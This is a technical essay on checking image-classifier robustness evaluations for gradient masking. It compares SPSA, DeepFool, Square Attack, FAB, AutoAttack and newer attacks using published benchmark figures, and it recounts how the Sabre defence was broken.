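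*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) compared SPSA with gradient attacks on 25 CIFAR-10 networks. SPSA used 256 samples and 15 iterations, and PGD used 25 iterations. AutoAttack served as the best available estimate of true robust accuracy. The table gives accuracies at 8/255 for seven of the networks.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
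| Undefended ResNet-18, 100 epochs | 97.5% | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained on FGSM examples at 16/255 | 71.0% | 77.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained on PGD examples at 8/255 | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% | 27.5% |
| Trained on PGD examples at 16/255 | 53.5% | 39.0% | 38.0% | 36.0% | 33.0% |
| Gradient clipping | 93.0% | 54.0% | 11.5% | 41.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5% | 76.0% | 73.5% | 73.0% | 39.0% |
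| Feature Scatter | 87.0% | 71.5% | 67.5% | 67.0% | 39.0% |

SPSA's accuracies are all whole percentages, while those for the other attacks are multiples of half a point. This suggests that SPSA ran on 100 images and the other attacks on 200. If so, an SPSA figure near 40% has a standard error of about five points, and differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

SPSA reduced the accuracy of the network trained on FGSM examples to 1%, even though that network was more accurate under FGSM than on clean images. Gomes plotted the loss along the gradient direction for such networks and found that it rose sharply close to the image and then fell again. A single large step overshoots the peak, which SPSA avoids by taking many steps. PGD also takes many steps and reduced accuracy to 0%, so the network's gradients are still useful to an iterative attack.

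SPSA reduced the undefended ResNet-18's accuracy to 0%, while FGSM left it at 43%. This contradicts Gomes's expectation that both FGSM and PGD would beat SPSA on any network without masked gradients, since this network had no defence to mask them. FGSM takes only one step, which is a poor way to search a curved loss. When SPSA beats FGSM, the most likely explanation is therefore that FGSM is weak. The result is a reason to suspect masking only if SPSA also beats a properly run iterative attack.

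SPSA left a lower accuracy than PGD on only three of the 25 networks, and never by more than two points. PGD greatly overestimated the robustness of three other networks. AutoAttack left accuracies lower than PGD by 34.5 points on Adversarial Interpolation, 28.5 on Feature Scatter and 11.5 on gradient clipping. On the remaining 22 networks, AutoAttack and PGD differed by at most eight points. A rule that flagged a network only when SPSA clearly beat PGD would have missed all three large overestimates.

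Gradient clipping is the clearest case of a network passing this check even though PGD overestimates its robustness. The method is ordinary training with a cap on the gradients that update the network's weights. SPSA did far worse than PGD on the resulting network, as the check requires. PGD left a robust accuracy of 11.5%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 0%.

SPSA and PGD nearly tied on Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter. SPSA lost to PGD by 2.5 to 12.5 points on the nine other published defences that Gomes tested, so a near-tie should have looked odd. The samples are too small to support a strong conclusion, but the near-ties are consistent with the earlier finding that a small gap can mean PGD is weak.

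### Why a defeat for SPSA proves little

Papers often use the check in reverse. *REGroup* (2020) tests a defence that combines rankings from several generative classifiers. It reports good accuracy under gradient attacks, SPSA and two other gradient-free attacks, and concludes that the defence doesn't mask gradients. It compares the defence with an ordinary softmax classifier under the same attacks. Higher accuracy than that classifier shows only that the attacks are less effective against the defence, which could be because the defence is robust or because it obstructs them.

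If sound gradients make SPSA lose, then a win for SPSA is evidence against sound gradients. But inferring sound gradients from a loss is a logical error, because SPSA can also lose when the gradients are bad if something else stops it from working.

The simplest reason for SPSA to fail is too little computation. With a batch size of 256, it left 29% accuracy even on an undefended ImageNet network. An evaluator who used the same batch size on a defence with masked gradients could miss a similar or larger share of adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues warn that SPSA has many settings that are hard to tune.

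Randomness can make both SPSA and PGD fail. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) distinguishes shattered gradients, which are missing or incorrect, from stochastic gradients, which depend on random draws at test time. SPSA handles many shattered gradients well because it doesn't need a derivative. With stochastic gradients it often does worse than PGD, because the noise affects it more. When SPSA loses to PGD for this reason, PGD may still be far from the best attack.

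To find out whether randomness is making the attacks fail, Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing the random draw to one value and attacking the resulting deterministic model. If the attacks still fail, they probably contain another fault. If they succeed, the evaluator can restore the randomness gradually and track how the success rate falls.

Flat outputs can also stop both SPSA and PGD. If a defence returns only a label, both might succeed on 3% of images, only because of their random starting points. SPSA hasn't beaten PGD, so the defence passes the check even if nearly every image has an adversarial example within the budget. The Boundary Attack, which needs only labels and moves along the decision boundary towards the original image, could find these examples.

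SPSA and PGD can also both miss adversarial examples that a targeted attack would find, no matter how many samples SPSA uses. When that happens, equal success rates are not evidence that either attack came close to the worst case.

### How far a defeat should change one's mind

As a hypothetical example, suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model masks its gradients enough to make PGD unreliable. A weak SPSA run would beat PGD 10% of the time if the gradients were masked and 1% of the time if they were sound. A strong run would beat PGD 80% of the time if the gradients were masked, and still 1% of the time if they were sound.

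If the weak run loses, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of masking as

0.30 × 0.90 / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.99) ≈ 0.28.

The same calculation gives the other three results.

| SPSA run | Belief in masking beforehand | After SPSA loses | After SPSA wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30% | 28% | 81% |
| Strong | 30% | 8% | 97% |

When a weak SPSA run loses to PGD, the evaluator learns little about whether the model masks its gradients, because the run would probably have lost even against a masked model. A win is strong evidence of masking whether the run is weak or strong, provided that SPSA rarely beats PGD when the gradients are sound. How informative a defeat is depends mainly on how often SPSA would beat PGD on a masked model, and papers that report a defeat seldom estimate this rate.

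The results from Gomes suggest that the chance may be low for a short run. On the three networks where PGD was most wrong, SPSA never beat it by more than half a point. Three networks are far too few to estimate the chance, but these results don't support the 80% in the example.

An evaluator can get better evidence by testing SPSA on a model known to be vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues recommend running any newly designed attack on defences that others have already broken, or on models deliberately built to be insecure. For SPSA, one could put a rounding step in front of an undefended classifier and attack it with exactly the settings planned for the real test. If SPSA fails there too, its failure on the new defence is not evidence of robustness. Success would be reassuring only about similar forms of masking, since a rounding step doesn't test how SPSA copes with randomness.

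### When DeepFool beats a stronger attack

DeepFool can't replace SPSA in this check because it depends on the model's gradients. If those are missing or useless, DeepFool and PGD usually both fail. The main exception is a vanishing cross-entropy gradient, which DeepFool avoids when run on logits. If DeepFool beats PGD with cross-entropy loss, a vanishing gradient may be the reason.

DeepFool is more useful for showing that a strong attack was run badly. A well-run PGD or Carlini-Wagner attack in the same norm should find smaller perturbations than DeepFool on most images. If it doesn't, the evaluator should first check the attack's code and settings.

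The AttackBench results of Cinà and colleagues include several such failures. The table compares optimality scores for the same model and norm. BIM, the basic iterative method, is PGD without the random start.

| Attack and library | Norm | Model | Score | DeepFool's score | Same attack in other libraries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, AdvLib | l2 | Adversarially trained | 29.4 | 50.0 | 86.4 to 94.9 |
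| PGD, AdvLib | l2 | Certified | 19.5 | 57.6 | 60.6 to 68.9 |
| BIM, ART | l2 | Adversarially trained | 23.8 | 50.0 | 95.3 |
| BIM, ART | l2 | Confidence-calibrated | 0.7 | 27.1 | 95.0 |
| Carlini-Wagner, AdvLib | l-infinity | Confidence-calibrated | 0.6 | 27.0 | 61.7 |

The PGD ranges cover Foolbox, ART and Torchattacks. They leave out DeepRobust because its score is unreliable. Its version of PGD succeeded on only 9.5% of images against the adversarially trained network, even with no limit on the perturbation.

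With no limit, all the attacks in the table's first column succeeded on at least 93% of images, and AdvLib's PGD and Carlini-Wagner succeeded on at least 99.5%. An evaluator who looked only at these success rates would have noticed little wrong. The comparison with DeepFool shows that the perturbations were far too large.

### Attack code or budget search?

AttackBench searches for the smallest budget at which a fixed-budget attack succeeds, so an imprecise search could lower PGD's score. In l2, the search starts with a budget of 1. It doubles the budget after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one of each, then repeatedly tries the midpoint, for ten runs in all. If PGD fails at 1 and succeeds at 2, the other eight runs narrow the answer to within about 0.004, an error too small to explain a score of 29.4.

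The search could still have gone wrong for AdvLib. It is the only library in the benchmark that lets each image in a batch have its own budget, so AttackBench may have run its attacks differently. But on the same adversarially trained network, the search worked for AdvLib's APGD, another fixed-budget attack, which scored 95.7 in l2, and for AdvLib's PGD in l-infinity, which scored 95.9.

The remaining possible causes are AdvLib's l2 version of PGD, its default settings, and the way AttackBench called it. The library's PyPI documentation, *Adversarial Library*, lists PGD only for l-infinity, but lists several other attacks for l2. The l2 version may therefore have been tested less or have kept steps designed for l-infinity. This is only a clue, because the documentation describes a release from 2026, about two years after the benchmark.

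ART's BIM result also suggests that the budget search is not the cause. On the adversarially trained network, ART's BIM scored 23.8 in l2, while ART's PGD scored 93.3 with the same kind of search. The two algorithms are almost identical, and BIM's lack of a random start can't explain the gap, because Foolbox's BIM scored 95.3. A fault or a poor default in ART's BIM is a more likely cause.

The budget search can't explain the Carlini-Wagner result, because AttackBench doesn't use it for minimum-norm attacks. AdvLib's implementation found an adversarial example for every image, but stopped after an average of only 307 forward passes out of the 2,000 available in total. The l-infinity version lowers a cap on the pixel changes in stages and stops when a stage fails. An early failure would leave a very large perturbation, which would explain the score of 0.6. The same code scored 94.9 on the adversarially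 trained network, so the problem depends on the model, and a test on one familiar network wouldn't have found it.

In their 2025 follow-up, Cinà and colleagues advise practitioners to audit attack code before using it, because library developers often rewrite attacks without checking them against the original. DeepFool is a quick way to start. On the adversarially trained network, Foolbox's DeepFool took 15.7 seconds, while AdvLib's faulty l2 PGD took 274.3 seconds.

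Beating DeepFool doesn't prove that the stronger attack is working well. On the confidence-calibrated network, Torchattacks' l2 Carlini-Wagner scored 44.8, above DeepFool's 27.1, but CleverHans's version scored 95.2. On the k-winners-take-all network, DeepFool scored 0.9, so almost any attack would beat it. DeepFool also needs checking. Carlini and colleagues consider it useful if applied correctly, but say that this takes more care than running a gradient attack for many iterations.

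DeepFool may help detect masking in another way. Gomes used it to find a point near the decision boundary, then compared the gradient there with the gradient at the original image. A low cosine similarity between the two gradients means the original gradient is a poor guide to the direction of the boundary. Gomes judged this the worst of five proposed measures of masking, partly because it depends on how well DeepFool works on each network.

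However, the cosine was lowest on the three networks where PGD most overstated robustness: 0.14 for gradient clipping, 0.16 for Adversarial Interpolation and 0.21 for Feature Scatter. The other 22 networks had values of at least 0.34. The measure did badly in Gomes's ranking because the ranking placed measures higher when they agreed with the failures of FGSM. It may be better at finding networks where PGD overstates robustness, but this pattern was noticed after the fact in three networks and needs testing on new ones.

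### The 2019 sanity tests

The comparison with gradient-free attacks is one of several tests that Carlini and colleagues proposed in 2019. Evaluators can run most of the others with the gradient attack alone.

- An iterative attack should succeed more often than a single-step attack.
- A larger budget should give a higher success rate.
- With a large enough budget, accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing.
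- With no limit on the perturbation, the attack should succeed on every image.
- Random sampling within the budget should not find adversarial examples that the attack missed.

As with the SPSA check, the best possible attack would pass these tests. A run that fails one has probably missed adversarial examples, perhaps because its steps were too large or it stopped too soon.

Some attack results are impossible for any model. Carlini and colleagues note that the median l2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9. If a paper reports a larger median distance to the nearest adversarial example, its attack must have failed, because replacing each digit with that most similar image would give a smaller median.

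The tests easily catch FGSM's failure on the network trained with FGSM examples at 16/255. The network's accuracy under FGSM rose from 77.0% at a budget of 8/255 to 88.5% at 16/255, so the attack was clearly failing, because a larger budget made it less successful. The tests are much less effective at catching PGD's failures on the three networks where Gomes found it most wrong.

| Test | Gradient clipping | Feature Scatter | Adversarial Interpolation |
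|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM, then PGD | 54.0%, 11.5% | 71.5%, 67.5% | 76.0%, 73.5% |
| Accuracy under PGD at 8/255, then 16/255 | 11.5%, 4.0% | 67.5%, 61.5% | 73.5%, 70.0% |
| Accuracy under PGD with no limit | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 | 0.0% | 39.0% | 39.0% |

Only Adversarial Interpolation fails a test in the table, because it still classifies some images correctly under unlimited PGD, which should leave none. Gradient clipping and Feature Scatter pass every test, although PGD overestimated their robust accuracy by 11.5 and 28.5 points respectively.

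Carlini and colleagues call the items on their evaluation checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They say that there are probably completely ineffective defences that satisfy all of them, and that some of the strongest defences known at the time, including the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, don't meet every recommendation. They included each item because it would have revealed a flaw in several real evaluations, and they ask readers not to follow the checklist mechanically.

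Some papers nevertheless treat passing such tests as proof. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) applies five similar tests to its defence and concludes that the method "does not use gradient masking". Accuracy was 44.83% under PGD with 40 steps and 76.81% with one step. Accuracy also fell steadily as the perturbation budget grew, to 8.12% at 64/255. But AutoAttack reduced it to 39.43% at the original budget, so 40-step PGD had overstated robust accuracy by at least 5.4 points even though the defence passed the tests.

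The paper's gradient-free test used adversarial examples made on another adversarially trained network. The defended model kept 70.13% accuracy on these examples, far more than under the white-box attack. This result depends heavily on how similar the two networks are, so it provides little evidence about the defended model's gradients.

The random-sampling test in the same paper was also weak. For each image that PGD hadn't broken, it tried 100,000 random points within the budget and found no adversarial examples. In an image the size of CIFAR-10's, the effects of random changes to thousands of pixel values on the margin mostly cancel out. If the margin is linear and the gradient's entries are roughly normally distributed, the best of 100,000 uniformly random points lowers the margin only about 6% as much as the best perturbation. Such a search would find adversarial examples only for images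 already very close to being misclassified.

The size of a change can be more informative than its direction. When Gomes doubled the budget from 8/255 to 16/255, accuracy under PGD fell by 26 to 34 points on nine of the published defences, but by only 6 points on Feature Scatter and 3.5 on Adversarial Interpolation. Both defences pass the test of whether attack success rises with the budget, but they stand out because their accuracy fell so little.

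Gomes similarly criticises the usual warning signs as crude because they mostly give a yes or no answer. One proposed alternative is the cosine between the perturbations that FGSM and PGD find for the same image, which takes far less computation than SPSA. At 8/255, the cosine averaged 0.45 for Adversarial Interpolation and 0.48 for Feature Scatter, against 0.65 to 0.77 for the other nine published defences. But it was also low for the undefended networks, at 0.06 to 0.29, and PGD reduced them all to 0% accuracy. A low cosine therefore doesn't mean that PGD has failed, and Gomes recommends comparing the value with that of a network of the same architecture known to be robust.

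## Running SPSA and DeepFool well, and stronger replacements

When SPSA or DeepFool fails, the result is informative only if the attack had a real chance of succeeding, which it seldom has with default settings. An evaluator can improve both attacks considerably with some care, but for most purposes newer attacks now do the same jobs better.

### Getting a useful result from SPSA

The number of random vectors matters most. A sensible procedure is to attack about a hundred images repeatedly, doubling the number of vectors each time until robust accuracy stops falling. The evaluator should then do the same with the number of iterations, because a run with good gradient estimates can still stop too early.

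*MemLoss* (2025), which proposes a form of adversarial training that reuses earlier adversarial examples, reports PGD results that level off. Robust accuracy was 52.23% after 40 steps, 52.13% after 200, and 52.10% after both 500 and 1,000. The paper concludes that the model doesn't obfuscate its gradients, but the figures show only that more steps wouldn't help. PGD would give an equally flat curve on a model whose gradient was zero everywhere. Similarly, a flat SPSA curve rules out too little computation as the cause of the attack's failure, but not other causes, such as a model that returns only labels.

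SPSA should use the margin loss on logits. Several values of the probe distance δ are worth trying, because the best one depends on the model.

For a randomised model, an evaluator who controls the random seed can improve on brute-force averaging by using the same seed for both probes of a vector. The model then makes the same random choices twice, and most of the noise cancels in the difference. Changing the seed for each new vector means that the average over vectors also averages over the model's randomness. The evaluator should test the final image with new seeds, because an image that fools the model under one seed may not fool it under another.

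### Getting a useful result from DeepFool

DeepFool should run on logits, and should consider all classes if there are few enough. The evaluator should run it without a perturbation budget, save the distance for every image, and then count how many distances are within ε.

DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, so a bisection along the line back to the original image often finds a closer adversarial example. Ten bisection steps take ten forward passes and locate a boundary crossing to within a thousandth of the perturbation's length. The evaluator should keep the closest misclassified image found, since the last point tested may be correctly classified.

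The norm of the attack has to match the claim under test. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the defence's stated threat model. A small l2 perturbation from DeepFool therefore counts against a defence claimed to be robust in l-infinity only if it also fits within the l-infinity budget.

### Reporting the results

The strength of an SPSA or DeepFool run depends heavily on its settings, so readers need to know them. For SPSA, these are the number of vectors, the total forward passes, the iterations, δ, the learning rate, the loss and the stopping rule. For DeepFool, they are the norm, the outputs it linearised, the number of candidate classes, the step limit and any final line search. For both attacks, readers also need the library version and the set of images.

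Per-image overlap with the main attack is just as useful, but papers report it far less often. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared PGD with an attack it calls C&W, confined to the same budget. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, PGD succeeded on 56.55% of images and C&W on 56.28%. Both succeeded on 54.71%, PGD alone on 1.84% and C&W alone on 1.57%. Running both therefore raises the success rate to 58.12%, although their separate rates are almost equal.

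An exact McNemar test can show whether such a difference is more than chance. It uses only the images on which exactly one attack succeeded and calculates how often a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly. On a test set of 10,000, PGD and C&W split 184 to 157, a probability of about 0.16, so neither is clearly stronger. PGD and SPSA split roughly 42 to 2 in the tests by Uesato and colleagues, a probability below one in a billion. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports such counts and probabilities for attacks that change only a few pixels. Whatever the probability, the images on which only the weaker attack succeeded still matter, because the test compares overall strength.

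### Square Attack

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) makes random changes to the input and keeps those that help, without estimating a gradient.

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, and in each stripe change each colour channel by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. In each colour channel, set the whole square's change to either +ε or −ε, and clip invalid pixel values.
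3. Run the model once. Keep the new image if the margin has fallen, and discard it otherwise.
4. Repeat with squares that shrink on a fixed schedule, until the label changes or the queries run out.

By default, the first squares cover 5% of the image, or about 50 by 50 pixels on a 224 by 224 image. Nearly every pixel value stays at the edge of its allowed range, where successful l-infinity perturbations usually lie.

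The square shape suits convolutional networks, whose filters each process a small square patch. For a given number of changed pixels, a square covers the largest number of whole patches. On an undefended ResNet-50, squares with one sign per colour channel needed 73 queries on average, compared with 401 for scattered pixels with independent signs.

With ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, Square Attack failed on at most 0.3% of correctly classified images from three undefended ImageNet networks. SignHunter, the attack closest to it in average queries, searches for the signs of the gradient and failed on up to 1.0%. Undefended networks are easy targets. The next table covers harder ones, where gradient masking weakened PGD. Clean logit pairing trains a network to give similar logits to pairs of images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. Bandits is a gradient-free attack based on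 finite differences.

| Network and budget | PGD, one run | PGD, many restarts | Bandits | SignHunter | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry network, MNIST, l2, 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% | 32.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Clean logit pairing, MNIST, l-infinity, 0.3 | 62.4% | 4.1% | 33.3% | 62.1% | 6.1% |
| Logit squeezing, MNIST, l-infinity, 0.3 | 70.6% | 5.0% | 37.3% | 65.7% | 2.6% |
| Clean logit pairing, CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 16/255 | 2.8% | 0.0% | 14.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
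| Logit squeezing, CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 16/255 | 27.0% | 1.7% | 27.7% | 13.2% | 7.2% |

The figures are robust accuracies, so lower means a stronger attack. Square Attack beat a single run of PGD every time. PGD needed 10,000 restarts to match it on the MNIST logit defences, and was still far behind on the Mądry network after 100. That network was trained against l-infinity attacks, and its gradients are a poor guide for l2 attacks. Bandits and SignHunter, which also use only the model's outputs, failed badly on several of these networks, so the failure of one gradient-free attack is weak evidence about how others will perform.

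Square Attack is usually weaker than PGD when the gradients are useful. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, found PGD stronger on most CIFAR-10 defences and Square Attack stronger on MNIST. One MNIST network trained with single-step attacks kept 91.37% accuracy under 500 steps of PGD but 79.66% under Square Attack.

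They chose Square Attack over SPSA for all the defences they compared because it was stronger on a CIFAR-10 network trained with their own defence, where it left 53.62% accuracy and SPSA left 56.59%. But their SPSA run used only 128 samples, a sixty-fourth of the batch that Uesato and colleagues used, so the result doesn't show that Square Attack would beat a thorough SPSA run. A better reason to prefer Square Attack is that it needs less compute. Even that short SPSA run takes 25,600 forward passes if each sample is one vector, more than twice Square Attack's limit in the ImageNet tests.

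Square Attack can also fail when the model returns only labels, because the margin never falls gradually and so can't guide the search. On a randomised model, it may keep a useless change because a single random output made the change look helpful.

### FAB

Croce and Hein's fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) starts like DeepFool, by linearising the classifier and choosing the nearest boundary. It then finds the points on that linearised boundary closest to the current image and to the original image, keeping both within the pixel limits to avoid DeepFool's trouble with clipping. DeepFool would move to the first point, but FAB moves to a weighted average of the two, with up to 10% of the weight on the second, and overshoots by about 5% so that it crosses the boundary. After each success, it records the distance, moves 10% of the way back to the original image and continues the search.

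The function f(x, y) = 1 − xy, on which DeepFool did poorly earlier, shows the difference. From (0.5, 0), the true minimum distance is 1.09, and DeepFool stops at 2. FAB's first success is slightly worse, at 2.1, because it deliberately overshoots. But three of its next four steps also succeed, at distances of 1.81, 1.52 and 1.33, and it continues searching after that.

On ten CIFAR-10 defences, Sriramanan and colleagues found that FAB left accuracy 1.0 to 5.1 points lower than 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy. Some of that advantage probably comes from the loss, since PGD with a margin-type loss also beat ordinary PGD on nine of the ten. On each of three adversarially trained networks, Liu and colleagues found between 212 and 215 images that FAB broke and PGD missed, or about 2% of the CIFAR-10 test set. An attack built on DeepFool's idea can therefore add to PGD, but it is no longer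 especially fast. FAB took about six times as long as the attack that Sriramanan and colleagues designed, which was slightly stronger on all ten defences.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

In 2020, Croce and Hein combined FAB and Square Attack with two versions of APGD to make AutoAttack. APGD is PGD with a step size that adapts to the progress of the search, so the user doesn't have to choose one. One version maximises cross-entropy, and the other uses the difference of logits ratio, which divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so large logits can't make its gradient vanish. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. In effect, FAB replaces DeepFool and Square Attack replaces SPSA, with no tuning for each model.

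RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack at fixed perturbation budgets, such as 4/255 in l-infinity for ImageNet. Researchers still used both RobustBench and AutoAttack in 2026. Liu and colleagues took five of their six ImageNet models from RobustBench and used AutoAttack as the standard to match. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* used AutoAttack with bisection over the budget to estimate the distance to the decision boundary for 388 FashionMNIST images. Like DeepFool, this gives one distance per image, but it uses a much stronger search.

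AutoAttack's main drawback is that it is slow. On a large ImageNet transformer, Liu and colleagues needed 111.92 hours on one graphics card to run AutoAttack and 3.12 hours to run their own attack.

### Newer comparisons of success rates

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested 13 black-box attacks on ImageNet defences at 4/255. Most were transfer attacks, which rely on a surrogate model. SignFlip uses only labels, and TREMBA combines surrogate models with queries to the target. The table gives success rates on some of the defended models.

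| Model | AutoAttack | Square Attack | SignFlip | TREMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53% | 20.58% | 4.6% | 4.06% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84% | 16.05% | 4.29% | 3.56% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87% | 15.09% | 3.79% | 3.22% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95% | 8.56% | 1.42% | 1.47% |
| Swin-L | 25.98% | 8.65% | 1.65% | 1.25% |

Square Attack was easily the strongest black-box attack on these models, but it succeeded only 33% to 41% as often as AutoAttack, so it is useful for checking gradient attacks but not for replacing them. The transfer attacks did badly partly because their surrogates were undefended. BASES, which combines several surrogates, had a success rate of 1.26% on Swin-L. When Djilani and colleagues switched to adversarially trained surrogates, the rate rose to 12.55%, above Square Attack's. A transfer attack may therefore fail because its surrogate was badly chosen.

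A May 2026 study by Liu and colleagues introduces SDM (sequential difference maximization), a gradient attack that first lowers the true class's probability. In later stages it pushes down the second-largest probability, then the third and so on, so that one wrong class can overtake the true one. This addresses a known defect of cross-entropy, which can rise without the label changing. On 190 images where C&W changed the label and PGD did not, PGD had reached a higher average cross-entropy than C&W.

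The next table gives success rates on four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. Liu and colleagues' ImageNet table lists "success rates" of 21% to 49% with no attack, so their figures seem to include images the model already misclassified.

| Training method | PGD | C&W | APGD | SDM | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 56.55% | 56.28% | 57.28% | 58.79% | 58.70% |
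| MART | 48.47% | 53.70% | 49.37% | 54.43% | 55.10% |
| HAT | 46.91% | 50.63% | 47.66% | 52.92% | 53.24% |
| LOAT | 45.10% | 49.28% | 45.96% | 51.04% | 51.39% |

SDM comes within 0.7 points of AutoAttack on all four networks with 15% to 20% of the computation. Liu and colleagues chose its settings on networks trained with the first two methods, which may have helped it there, but its lead over PGD is just as large on the other two. Their figures for CIFAR-10 at 16/255 show that APGD succeeded on 92.93% of images and SDM on 92.63%, which contradicts their claim that SDM was the strongest single attack at every budget they tried.

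In the l2 tests, PGD's success rate rose from 98.70% to 99.99% as the budget increased from 2.0 to 3.0, while C&W's stayed between 94.27% and 94.74%. A working attack should approach 100% as the budget grows, so SDM's l2 lead over C&W is probably due partly to a faulty C&W baseline. Liu and colleagues did not run SPSA or DeepFool.

### How Sabre passed peer review

Sabre, a defence accepted at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference, processes each image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, showed that Sabre's published results already contained clear signs of failure.

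Accuracy was about 92.66% at an l-infinity budget of 0.5, where it should be no better than guessing. On a speech dataset, accuracy rose from 83.57% with no attack to 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD. In another comparison, 100-step PGD was less effective than single-step FGSM. The evaluation included no gradient-free or label-only attacks. These faults were easy to find. When Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and screenshots of the paper, it identified the first two.

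The cause was one line in the evaluation code, which computed the gradient as if Sabre's processing step left the image unchanged and so discarded a useful gradient. Sabre's designers then released three more versions, and Carlini broke each of them.

| Version | Problem | Carlini's change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | An approximate gradient replaced a good one | Removed the approximation | 0% accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
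| Second | A rounding step had a gradient that pointed the wrong way | Approximated the gradient | 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10; 21% attack success on MNIST |
| Third | Rounding to eight levels made the gradient zero | Skipped the rounding during the attack | 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
| Fourth | PGD raised accuracy to 100% | Reversed the direction of each step | 4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |

SPSA would probably have exposed the first version, because the bad gradient would not have affected it. The second version would have been harder to expose on MNIST, where the defence rounded every pixel to 0 or 1. Most MNIST pixels are already close to one of those values, so probes of 0.01 would rarely change the rounded image. But the evaluators didn't need SPSA to see that something was wrong, because their own results included the comparison between PGD and FGSM.

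### Why an adaptive attack is still necessary

The Sabre paper describes the defence as robust to adaptive attacks. Sabre's designers told Carlini that by this they meant AutoAttack had not succeeded more often than PGD. An adaptive attack is one that the evaluator designs for a particular defence, whereas AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every model. AutoAttack's designers regard it and adaptive attacks as complementary.

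Carlini and colleagues consider testing against adaptive attacks the most important part of any paper on a defence, because even the best existing attacks may work poorly on a new one. They call tests against non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient" and of very limited use. By that standard, no list of results from SPSA, DeepFool, Square Attack and AutoAttack can show that a new defence is robust. The evaluator should also ask why the defence might stop a standard attack, then change the attack to get around it. Results from standard attacks can help with this. If only SPSA breaks certain images, for instance, the evaluator can trace the gradient through the model on those images and look for where it goes wrong.

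### Whether to keep SPSA and DeepFool

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, which used SPSA in 2026 to check for gradient masking, gives the best recent argument for it. SPSA was weaker than PGD on most of the models, but not on a classifier that approximates a Laplacian kernel with 50,000 random features. The table gives that classifier's accuracy on KMNIST.

| Budget | PGD | SPSA |
|---|---|---|
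| 1/255 | 87.22% | 77.11% |
| 8/255 | 84.62% | 30.12% |
| 20/255 | 81.08% | 8.55% |
| 55/255 | 59.37% | 8.04% |

At 8/255, SPSA left accuracy 54.5 points lower than PGD did. Tested with PGD alone, this classifier would have looked like one of the most robust in the study. A likely cause is fine oscillation in the loss, since the classifier adds up many waves with random frequencies, some extremely high. The study reports gradient masking for this kind of model regardless of the training loss.

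DeepFool's recent uses are less convincing. In 2025, Zarras used it as one of four attacks to compare undefended networks, and the work on Rydberg reservoir learning used it at a fixed budget. Its main advantage over SPSA is speed, which makes it a useful first check on a slower attack.

Another reason to keep both attacks is to compare results with older papers, but the settings must match. An SPSA result with 128 samples isn't comparable with one that used 8,192, even on the same network and at the same perturbation budget.

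But a long table of attacks can look thorough even when most of the rows add nothing. Carlini criticised the Sabre evaluation for listing several nearly identical attacks instead of one strong adaptive attack. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which tests image classifiers for voting, also favours a single strong attack. With cross-entropy loss, every iterative attack it ran on a ResNet-20 suffered from gradient masking. One of them, a version of PGD with momentum, left the model with 16% accuracy even when it could change every pixel to any value. Instead of adding more attacks, the researchers worked on one, APGD, until it overcame the masking.
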